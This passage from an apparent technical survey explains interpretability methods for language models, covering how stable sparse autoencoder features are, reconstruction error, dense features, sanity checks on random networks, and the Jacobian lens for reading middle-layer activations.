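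The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) covers a proof of absorption for pairs like this. The proof compares only one family of dictionaries, so it doesn't establish whether the best possible dictionary would absorb. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives splitting more generally. In an optimal dictionary, features must be able to switch off separately, and "pet" can't switch off while "dog" is active. On this account, the training objective itself leads to splitting, even if training goes perfectly. Sparse features that occur independently don't have this problem, and dictionary learning recovers them stably.

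Even training the same SAE twice on the same model and data might yield different concepts, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). This fits the partial recurrence that Delisle and Tan measured. Such results have led many researchers to suspect that an SAE's features depend on its settings and random starting point as much as on the model.

Peng and colleagues argued against this view in October 2026. They suppose that a model builds its vectors from a fixed set of "atomic" features, some much more common than others. An SAE with room for m features should then find the most common ones, and a larger SAE should find the same ones plus some rarer ones. They prove a version of this, which they call the recovery principle. If pᵢ is the share of inputs on which atomic feature i is active, a well-trained SAE of size m recovers it whenever

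pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where T(m) is the sum of these shares for all the features after the m most common, and C is a constant. The proof also requires the SAE to allow the right number of active features.

The guarantee is weak. If the shares fall off as 1/i², for example, T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of m. Multiplying the dictionary size by 100 would multiply that number by 10. The case for the theory therefore depends mostly on experiments.

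Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. The SAEs had 32 active features per text at the smaller sizes and up to 128 at the largest. Of the 4,096 features in a mid-sized SAE, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs. Two features matched if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which random directions in thousands of dimensions essentially never reach. When they instead compared which texts activated the features and how strongly, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%.

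Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across SAEs trained on different collections of text, such as one derived from Wikipedia and one without Wikipedia text. Each SAE had 16,384 features, 64 active at a time. For principal components, the median share that matched was 1% and the maximum was 15%.

If the theory is right, a broad feature that splits into narrower ones and disappears as the dictionary grows should return once there is room for all of them. In Gemini, this happened with a feature for text starting with "a". At 512 features, one feature fired for 88–100% of the inputs starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". At 2,048, the closest equivalent fired for only 24% of the "ab" inputs and 39% of the "as" inputs, because separate features now covered them. At 131,072, a general "a" feature was back and fired for at least 93% of the "ab", "ap" and "as" inputs, alongside narrower features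 for each pair of letters.

The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest one. Splitting may therefore result mainly from allowing too few active features. Work by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, covered in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, supports this explanation. They found that SAEs mix correlated features when L0 is too low, and concluded that many commonly used SAEs have this problem. Raising L0 too far also produces bad mixtures.

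A direction that persists between dictionaries can still be a mixture of features, because two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 share only about half their squared length. For example, the 2,048-feature dictionary contains a direction that is mostly "ab" with some general "a" mixed in, and it would count as a match for the pure "ab" feature. The roughly 2,900 directions that persist from the 4,096-feature dictionary make up only about 2% of the largest dictionary. Most of that dictionary's features are rarer, and the theory predicts that rare features are less reliable.

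Peng and colleagues also haven't tested residual streams, though they suggest it as a next step. That is where Delisle and Tan found the unstable features caused by massive activations. The two sets of experiments are compatible, since many common features may be stable while others depend on the training run. A researcher with a single SAE can't tell which features are stable.

### How features get their labels

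Researchers still label most features the way Cunningham and colleagues did in 2023. They have a language model describe the texts that activate a feature, then test the description on new texts. In that study, labels for SAE features had higher correlation scores than labels for principal components or single coordinates in early layers, but hardly higher in the last layer.

In most current tests, a language model gives a yes-or-no answer instead of predicting how strongly a feature activates. In detection scoring, it predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a sentence. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the highlighted words are the ones that activate the feature. Guessing gets 50% right in both tests, and median scores are typically 70–80%, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025).

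They used these tests on SAEs for the MLP outputs of Llama 3.2 1B, with 131,000 features per layer and 32 active per token. Out of about two million features, they found 540 that were mainly active in one language. Their median scores were 75% for detection and 76% for fuzzing. Averaged over both tests, when the language model predicted from a label that a feature would be active, it was right 85% of the time, but it found only 64% of the active cases, which means the labels tended to be too narrow.

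A label can also score reasonably well while leaving out what distinguishes the feature. Two of the features specific to English, both in the MLP of layer 15, got labels about conversational fragments and about things like numbers, dates and punctuation, with no mention of English. If all the examples are in English, they give the labelling model no evidence that the language matters. The same problem can make a label too broad. "Legal text" would separate court rulings from recipes even if the feature only responds to citations.

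Rarer features tend to be easier to label. McDougall and colleagues found slightly lower scores for frequently active features in Gemma 3 1B.

Labels can also come from a feature's effect on the output. Multiplying a dictionary direction by the unembedding matrix gives each vocabulary token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are the ones the feature promotes most. For one AdaptiveK feature in Gemma-2-9B, the top tokens were variants of "title", including the German "Titel". Researchers can also check a label by ablation, which means removing the feature and measuring how the output changes. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the score for "s" as the next token. They also found two other apostrophe features, one for words like "we'll" and one for words like "don't", so "apostrophes" would have been an incomplete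 label for any of the three.

### Other ways to find the directions

An SAE trained on one layer doesn't show which of its features correspond to those in the next. Lawson and colleagues avoid this problem with multi-layer SAEs, which use one dictionary for the whole residual stream and treat each layer's activation as a separate training example. Since the stream carries information forward, they expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. Across ten million tokens, many features were active at several layers. But on any one token, a feature was often active at only one layer, which varied from token to token. Training a multi-layer SAE takes about as much compute as training a separate SAE for every layer.

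Another design, the crosscoder, combines the activations from several layers into one input and gives each feature a separate direction at each layer, so it can follow a concept whose direction changes from layer to layer. Gemma Scope 2 includes crosscoders that cover four layers of each model.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, start from the neurons instead. They record the neuron activations in one MLP layer over many tokens, put them in a matrix A with one column per token, and look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

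A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z defines a feature as a combination of a limited number of neurons. Y contains the strength of each feature on each token and has no negative entries. Multiplying a column of Z by the MLP's second matrix gives the direction that the feature writes to the residual stream. There is no encoder to train, and features are easier to label because Y directly shows which tokens activate each one.

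The study used only 100 to 400 features per layer in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. To test a label, it had a language model write five sentences that fit the label and five neutral ones, then compared how closely the neuron activations matched the feature on each set. More than three quarters of the features matched the fitting sentences better. This test is easy to pass, but public SAEs trained on MLP outputs did about as well or worse. The features also steered the model's text toward a concept better than SAE features did. Neither test measures how much of the activation variance a few hundred features explain.

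Applying the method again to the features it had learned produced broader ones, such as a programming feature that combined separate JavaScript and Python features. The features for different weekdays shared a core group of neurons, and each also had a few neurons of its own.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, question what an SAE's feature strengths are supposed to measure. They define a concept as a property with a fixed set of possible values, such as tense or topic, and prove that under certain conditions a model's activation is approximately

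x ≈ A [log p(z₁ | text), log p(z₂ | text), …] + b

Here A is a matrix, b is a fixed vector, and p(z₁ | text) gives the probability of each possible value of concept z₁, given the text so far. If this is right, the quantities to recover are log probabilities, and zero means the concept is certainly present, because log 1 = 0, whereas an SAE treats zero as absence. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the sparsity penalty to the probabilities instead of their logarithms, and drop the rule that sets negative readings to zero. They tested 12 versions on Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models and report better results than SAEs, including on a set of 113 datasets.

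The theorem assumes that text comes from human-interpretable concepts, which is much of what interpretability researchers want to find out. It also assumes that the text so far leaves almost no doubt about the values of those concepts, which is often false in the middle of a sentence. The theorem applies to the vector after the last layer, from which the model directly computes its next-token probabilities. The proof doesn't guarantee that activations in the middle of the model have the same form.

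## What learned features miss, and what they find in untrained networks

An SAE's reconstruction almost always differs from the original activation. The difference may come from features that the dictionary is too small to include, which a larger SAE would eventually capture. It may also contain something that no short list of features can describe, however large the dictionary.

### Dark matter

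Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with up to 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, rescaled to equal length. They fitted the unexplained share of the variance with the curve

0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. On this curve, an SAE with as much compute as GPT-4 itself would leave about 15% unexplained, and no amount of compute would bring the figure below 9%. This is a long extrapolation, since the real SAEs took only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's compute. Gao and colleagues suggested that the constant might reflect noise, or some other kind of structure in the activations.

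Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, gave the unexplained variance its nickname, "dark matter". They studied publicly released SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using only tokens after the 200th in each passage, which leaves out massive activations at the first token. For each SAE, they looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation. This splits the activation into three parts:

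x = x̂ + Bx + remainder

The Djokovic example shows why a missing feature would end up in Bx. If the dictionary has no England direction, the error on every text about England contains that direction, scaled by how strongly England is present. A weighted sum of the coordinates can recover that strength, so a matrix can predict that part of the error. It can't fully predict errors caused by a threshold, such as when an SAE drops a feature at strength 0.4 but keeps it at 0.6.

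The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. It predicted less for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active features. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. A weighted sum of the activation's coordinates explained 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Larger SAEs tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. The cosine similarity between Bx and x was about 0.5. It would have been near 1 if the matrix were only correcting for shrinkage.

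The remainder, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed a roughly constant share of the total variance in the middle layers as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0. They inferred that the features a larger SAE picks up come from the linear part, and that scaling alone may never capture the rest. In some other layers, the nonlinear part did shrink a little.

One test of whether the two parts differ was to train a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its labels were about 5 percentage points more accurate. Both differences are in the expected direction but small, so the nonlinear part may still contain some missing features. Replacing the original SAE's encoder with a slower search for the best feature strengths cut the total unexplained variance by only 3–5% and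 left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

Later work has identified some reasons activations are hard to reconstruct. One is massive activations, though the bypass experiments by Delisle and Tan suggest that they aren't the main cause in most models. Another is that some information in the residual stream is needed all the time, and a method that rewards features for being off is poorly suited to representing it.

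### Features that are active much of the time

Many SAEs contain dense features, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines as features active on more than 10% of tokens. Because training is supposed to produce sparse features, researchers suspected that the dense ones were artifacts of training.

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features are a quirk of SAE training, using layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the space spanned by a trained SAE's dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE still learned dense ones. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. Dense features therefore come from a particular part of the residual stream, not from a quirk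 of training. The experiment doesn't show that each dense feature is a natural unit, because many different sets of directions span the same space.

Most dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE's feature strengths can't be negative, so it needs two features to cover both directions along a line. Sun and colleagues found six types:

| Type | What the features track or do |
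|---|---|
| Position | How far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text |
| Meaningful word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, as opposed to a word like "the" |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text |
| Nullspace | Directions that the unembedding almost ignores |
| Alphabet | Raise or lower the scores of next tokens that start with a particular letter |
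| Principal component | The activation's position along PC1 |

The types appear at different depths. Features that track sentences, paragraphs and parts of speech are mostly in early layers, context-binding features are in the middle layers, and alphabet features become dense only in the last layer.

Nullspace features write to directions that barely affect which token the model predicts, but they can affect how confident the prediction is. Removing one pair of them made the model's predictions noticeably more certain. The effect mostly disappeared when Sun and colleagues held the scaling factor of the final normalisation fixed. This suggests that the model lengthens its vector in directions that the unembedding ignores, so that normalisation shrinks everything else and the prediction becomes less confident. A description of the texts that activate such a feature would not reveal this effect.

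Context-binding features pose a different labelling problem, because what they represent seems to change from text to text. In one text, a pair of these features seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model's writing with such pairs and had a language model judge which of the two features each continuation resembled. The judge rated 2–5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53–80% when given examples from other texts. These features may work like variables that hold the current topic, in which case no fixed label would be correct.

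Dense features are a small share of the dictionary but a larger share of the features active on an average token. At layer 25, the 21 dense alphabet features were 20% of all dense features, so there were about 100 in total. If each is active on at least 10% of tokens, they account for at least 10 active features per token on average. An activation can still be a sum of a few directions, but dense features contradict the assumption that every feature is rarely active. The argument for superposition relies on that assumption to keep interference low.

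Some recent SAEs, like those of Gemma Scope 2, are trained with a penalty that eliminates dense features. The penalty doesn't remove the dense information from the activations, so the SAE has to spread it over other features or leave it in its reconstruction error. Sun and colleagues argue for methods that can represent dense information directly. They explained fewer than half of the dense features they found, and some of the rest may just be noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

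### Running the model on reconstructed activations

Explained variance doesn't show whether the missing part affects the model's predictions. To find out, researchers run the model up to one layer, replace each activation there with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers as usual, and measure how much the prediction loss rises.

The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance, but splicing one into the model raises the loss by 0.115 nats per token, which lowers the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct next token by about 11%. Later layers can use directions that hold very little of the variance, so even a small total error can remove much of the information they use.

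According to Engels and colleagues, Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same length. Random changes are a weak baseline, though, because most random directions hardly affect the model. Two follow-up studies compared the errors with changes that pointed from one real activation toward another, and the difference disappeared. In Engels and colleagues' own tests, the linear and nonlinear parts of the error both raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size.

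Many papers report the damage as a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_original is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is its loss when every activation at that layer is replaced with zeros. L_zero is a poor baseline because setting the whole residual stream to zero erases everything the model has computed so far, which makes the loss so high that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

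Suppose a model's loss is 2.5 nats normally, 2.7 with the SAE spliced in, and 12.5 with the activations ablated. The SAE then recovers 98% of the loss. But if ten times as much training compute lowers the loss by only 0.2 nats, the model with the SAE performs only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Gao and colleagues reported nearly the same result for GPT-4. Splicing in their 16-million-feature SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the resulting model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

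Expressing the damage as lost compute gives a much better sense of scale, but it requires knowing how loss falls with compute for that family of models, which is expensive to measure. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, still reports the weaker score, loss recovered relative to replacing the activations with zeros. The 10% figure applies to one SAE at one layer of a model from 2023, so it is weak evidence of how current SAEs would do on current models.

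Researchers have also tried to reduce the damage without a better dictionary. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025), Chen, Engels and Tegmark kept the SAE fixed and finetuned the language model to work with it. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, reports that this cut the increase in loss by 30–55%, and that the damage compounds when several layers run on reconstructions. However, the features now describe an altered model. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead changes the SAE's training so that newly fitted linear classifiers give similar outputs on the original and reconstructed activations. This guarantee doesn't extend to the model's later layers, which were trained on the original activations and aren't refitted.

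### SAEs trained on random networks

If a model's loss rises only slightly when we replace its activations with a reconstruction built from the features, the features contain the information the model needs. But neither this result nor well-fitting labels would show that the features are the units the model learned. One way to test what such scores mean is to apply the whole method to an untrained network.

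Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made three random versions of each model. The first was the model before training. The second replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and the third did the same but kept the trained embedding and unembedding. As a control, they also fed the trained model random noise in place of its token embeddings, with new noise for each occurrence of a word.

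They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active features on each version, sampled 100 features per SAE, and had Llama 3.1 70B label them and take the fuzzing test described earlier. In the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained one, while the noise control scored close to chance. Explained variance was often similar too. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M.

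However, similar explained variance may not mean similar quality. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 dominates in the trained Pythia models but not in untrained copies, so a large part of the trained models' scores probably comes from a component that is easy to reconstruct. Splicing can't show whether the quality is similar, because a random network predicts so badly that its loss hardly depends on the SAE.

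SAEs probably find features in a random network because text is sparse, since any one word is absent from most positions. Suppose the embeddings x are a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z holds their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the sparse strengths z unchanged. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that passing data through a random MLP could also make it easier to describe sparsely. They don't know whether this effect or the sparsity preserved from the text matters more in transformers.

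The features did differ between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features respond more to meaning than to particular words. In the random versions, it stayed low because most features responded to one or a few tokens.

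This matches what defenders of SAEs replied. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a LessWrong thread, Leo Gao blames the evaluation methods and bets that the features from random networks are much worse. Another participant points out that single-token features are the easiest to label, since "activates on this token" predicts them perfectly, and that an SAE on a random transformer wouldn't find the position feature they had found in a trained one. Anthropic had also tried a random one-layer model in its first SAE paper in 2023, and found many single-token features, along with others that its researchers couldn't interpret.

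Heap and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs may well capture more in trained transformers than in random ones. But their control shows that a high average labelling score isn't enough to conclude that an SAE has found something the model learned. To support that conclusion, a study would need to show that its features capture more than single tokens, or compare them with features from a random copy of the same model.

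### SAEs with random parts

Randomising the SAE instead of the model tests whether the learned directions matter. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some of their weights fixed at random values. In one version, the dictionary directions never changed. In another, they could move, but only while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A further version froze the encoder, so that each feature measured a random direction. These are the results at layer 12 for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active features:

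| SAE | Explained variance | Classification accuracy, one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 78.5% | 65.9% | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen | 57.0% | 69.2% | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 47.5% | 63.8% | 0.64 |

The classification test, where guessing scores 50%, picks the single feature that best identifies a concept such as sentiment. The editing score measures whether adjusting some feature strengths can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without affecting others, such as the language people speak there. Labels for the near-random SAE were also almost as accurate as those for the fully trained one (0.88 against 0.90).

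Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't certify that an SAE has found meaningful features. The near-random SAE may do well at classification simply because, among 73,728 features, some will match any given concept by chance. But it is still partly trained. With a similarity of 0.8, up to 36% of each direction's squared length can come from training, and the encoder trains without restrictions. When the directions are completely frozen, explained variance drops by 28 points and editing gets clearly worse. The experiment therefore shows that good scores don't require precise directions, but not that training adds nothing.

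The same study also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered only 3. The features were recoverable, since the fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

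That last pattern agrees with Peng and colleagues' recovery principle, which holds that an SAE finds the most common features first. The artificial space is also very crowded. It has 100 dimensions, but by a bound that Garg and colleagues proved, reading 20 active features out of 3,200 with weighted sums would take on the order of thousands. We therefore can't infer from this test what share of a real model's features an SAE recovers. The test does show that an SAE can explain 71% of the variance while missing more than 90% of the features.

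Another check, which takes fewer resources, is to train the same SAE again from a different seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this on several models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. For an SAE with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs, so one SAE's dictionary can't be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses. Features that recur aren't necessarily meaningful either, since two SAEs could find the same single-token features in a random network.

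### When features overlap

Even if an SAE passed all these checks, it would still be difficult to say how much of an activation each concept explains, because overlapping directions don't contribute separately. In the Djokovic example, tennis, victory and England have strengths of 2, 2 and 1. The squared lengths of their contributions are 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 9, but the squared length of their sum is 15.72. The other 6.72, or 43%, comes from the overlaps between tennis and victory and between victory and England. Any rule for dividing an overlap between its two features would be arbitrary.

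In September 2026, Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measured how large this effect is in real SAEs. They define the effective interference between features i and j as

I = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × (average of zᵢzⱼ over all tokens)

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the features' directions and zᵢ and zⱼ are their strengths. Two directions can overlap heavily without interfering if they are never active together. The second factor is the share of tokens on which both features are active, multiplied by the average product of their strengths on those tokens, so the measure also separates frequent weak interactions from rare strong ones. A positive value means that the two contributions reinforce each other, and a negative one means that they partly cancel.

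Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs of four designs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features and a target of 40 active per token. When the encoder and decoder had separate weights, as in most current SAEs, the sizes of the positive and negative interactions added up to about 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length. Their net effect was still about 15–25%.

In simplified SAEs that use the same weights for reading and writing, the overlap between feature directions across the whole dictionary grew during training. Effective interference still fell from its peak, because features that were active together became more distinct. In SAEs with separate encoders, features that were often active together kept overlapping decoder directions, but each feature's encoder learned not to respond to the other feature.

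Effective interference describes how an SAE divides up its reconstruction, and a high value doesn't mean that the features are wrong or that the model confuses them. The value would also change if a feature split in two. But interference does mean that the shares explained by individual features can't be assumed to add up to 100%. The headline's original activation, (3.2, 2.2, 0.9), has a squared length of 15.89. Rebuilding it from tennis and victory alone leaves a squared error of 1.17, so those two explain 93%. Rebuilding it from England alone leaves 12.81, so England explains 19%, which brings the total to 112%.

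## Rebuilding activations from vocabulary directions

SAE features come without names, so researchers have to label them afterwards. A language model's vocabulary could supply the names instead. If each token had its own direction at every layer, researchers could rebuild activations from those directions and would already know which token each one stood for.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues worked out such directions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several related models. Their July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It assigns each token the direction that makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to output that token now or later.

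### Three ways to read a middle layer

An older method, the logit lens, multiplies a middle-layer activation by the unembedding matrix, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works well near the end of the model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that earlier layers may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next step of the computation, because only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding. The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, favours certain tokens, and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

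The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, using a matrix and a constant vector. Researchers train the correction so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the model's output, which can differ from what the activation represents at that layer.

The J-lens also uses one matrix per layer, but *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that this matrix comes from the model's own derivatives and not from training on a decoding objective. Suppose we change one coordinate of an activation by a tiny amount and let the rest of the model run. The final-layer vector changes slightly at the same position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change, with a row for each coordinate of the final vector and a column for each coordinate of the activation. The J-lens matrix is its average:

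J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the activation at position t, and h_final(t′) is the final-layer vector at position t′, which is either t or later. The average covers both positions and 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each. To read an activation h, researchers compute

scores = W_U norm(J h)

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout. The direction for each token is one row of the product W_U J.

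A two-dimensional example shows what J corrects. Suppose the unembedding row for "red" is (1, 0), so the model outputs "red" when the first coordinate of its final vector is large. Suppose also that the later layers double the second coordinate of the middle-layer activation and write the result to the first coordinate of the final vector. The direction for "red" at the middle layer is then (0, 2). Before normalisation, the logit lens gives an activation of (0, 1) a score of 0 for "red", while the J-lens gives it a score of 2.

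For each text sample, the calculation takes one forward pass and as many backward passes as the residual stream has dimensions. After that, reading an activation takes one matrix multiplication per layer, plus the unembedding. Gurnee and colleagues found that a J-lens averaged over only 10 samples beat the other two lenses, and that more samples helped modestly. Their public code skips the first 16 positions of each sample, a choice that Petrowitsch and colleagues attribute to the unusual statistics of attention sinks.

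### What the average keeps

The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how it uses a concept in that prompt. Averaging over prompts is meant to keep only the general tendency, but effects that vary between contexts can cancel. If the later layers multiplied the second coordinate by 2 in half of all contexts and by −2 in the other half, the average would be zero, and the J-lens would miss a direction that affects the output in every context.

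Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make this precise. For a direction v of length one, they show that

‖Jv‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

The first factor, a, is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final layer. The other two lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ measures how similar the effect is at different later positions, and ρ_c measures how similar it is across contexts. In the cancelling example, a is 2 but ρ_c is 0. The J-lens therefore favours properties that stay relevant for many tokens, such as the topic of a document, over properties that change from one token to the next, such as word type.

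None of the three factors depends on how much the activation varies along v. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the directions the J-lens favours can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. Suppose an activation has two coordinates with variances of 99 and 1. If the later layers read only the second, every token direction points along it, so these directions can explain at most 1% of the variance. If they read only the first, the limit is 99%. A low share for vocabulary directions therefore doesn't show that the method has failed, but the theory doesn't predict a low share either, so the share has to be measured.

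An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them, and the same study found that the average looked different from the individual matrices in four open models. In all four, the directions the average weights most heavily were still more consistent than random ones on new text.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) finds that the effect is concentrated on a few positions a short distance ahead. Ostrow and colleagues object to part of that analysis because it assumes that activations follow a bell curve, which massive activations rule out.

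Averaging separately over different kinds of position can reduce cancellation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey do this in the J++-lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues describe. The lens sorts a layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the eight matrices with weights. Ayonrinde and Lindsey choose the weights so that the lens reads out the known intermediate step in each of a set of test questions, such as "heart" in a question about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood. This improves the readouts but makes the lens depend partly on which questions they chose.

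### Testing the lenses on unspoken concepts

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues used prompts where the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one prompt, the answer was "red" and the intermediate concept was Mars. The J-lens readout went from "color" to "Mars" to "red" through the layers. The logit lens showed fragments like "vah" and "valea" before showing "Mars" and "red" in the later layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onward and never ranked "Mars" first.

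Gurnee and colleagues then scored the lenses on six sets of prompts covering multi-step questions, word associations, translation, arithmetic, rhyme planning and misspelled words. A lens recovers a concept at k if the concept is among its top k tokens at any layer. They combined the recovery rates for a range of k into one score, which is 1 if the concept always ranks first. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-step questions and associations. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes, where the next token was just a full stop or a line break.

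A lens scores well on these tests by showing something other than the answer. When the researchers instead measured how well each lens agreed with the model's next-token prediction, the tuned lens was best at every layer and the J-lens was worst through most of the model. However, some of the tuned lens's accuracy has little to do with the activation. In the first third of the layers, its matrix has almost no effect, and its advantage over the logit lens comes from its constant vector, which doesn't depend on the text.

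Intervening on a token's direction is a better test of whether the direction means what its label suggests. On multi-step questions, removing J-lens directions changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. J-lens directions also work in models other than Claude. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that in 18 of 19 open models, adding a word's direction halfway through the model made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested.

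### Why J-space is not a subspace

Each token has a direction, and a vocabulary has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. The directions therefore typically span the whole space, and some weighted sum of them matches any activation exactly. Measuring how much of an activation lies in their span would be uninformative, because the result would be close to 100% for any activation.

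Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict the sums to at most k J-lens directions with no negative weights, where k is usually 25 or less. They define J-space as the set of all vectors that can be written this way. For one choice of k directions, the sums form a cone that starts at the origin, and J-space is the union of the cones for every possible choice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a k of 25, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ cones.

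A linear subspace contains the sum of any two of its vectors and every multiple of each vector, including negative multiples. J-space meets neither condition. For example, if the two token directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and k is 1, J-space consists of two rays. Neither ray contains the sum of the directions, (1.6, 0.8), or the negative multiple (−1, 0). If k is 2, J-space is the whole wedge between the rays, which still excludes (−1, 0).

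To measure the share of an activation that lies in J-space, researchers have to find the nearest point to it across all 10¹⁰⁰ cones, which are too many to check one by one. If J-space were a subspace, they could use one fixed projection to get the part of any activation that lies inside it.

Instead they use a greedy search called gradient pursuit, which adds one direction at a time. Suppose the activation h is (3, 1) and the directions are again (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The search runs as follows:

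1. Multiply h by each direction. The products are 3 and 2.6, so the search picks (1, 0) and gives it a weight of 3.
2. Subtract (3, 0) from h, which leaves (0, 1). The squared length of h is 10 and the leftover's is 1, so one direction explains 90% of the squared length.
3. Multiply the leftover by the other direction. The product is 0.8, which is positive, so the search adds (0.6, 0.8).
4. Adjust both weights for the best fit. They become 2.25 and 1.25, and 2.25 × (1, 0) + 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1), so two directions explain all of it.

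The first weight falls from 3 to 2.25 because the second direction partly points the same way. If h were (3, −1), the product in step 3 would be −0.8, and the search would stop at 90% because it can't use a negative weight.

Decomposing an activation this way also gives a less repetitive list than ranking tokens by score. If "limit" and "limits" have nearly the same direction, both will score highly, but once the search has used one of them, the leftover contains little of the other. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best combination. For example, while a concept is still forming, the search may pick a related token and only pick the right one a few layers later.

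### The share of an activation in J-space

To find out how many directions are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations with more and more J-lens directions and compared each improvement with the improvement from random directions. Occupancy is the number of directions at which the J-lens stops doing better than random directions. Occupancy is near zero in the first third of the model. In the workspace layers, from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, the median is about 25.

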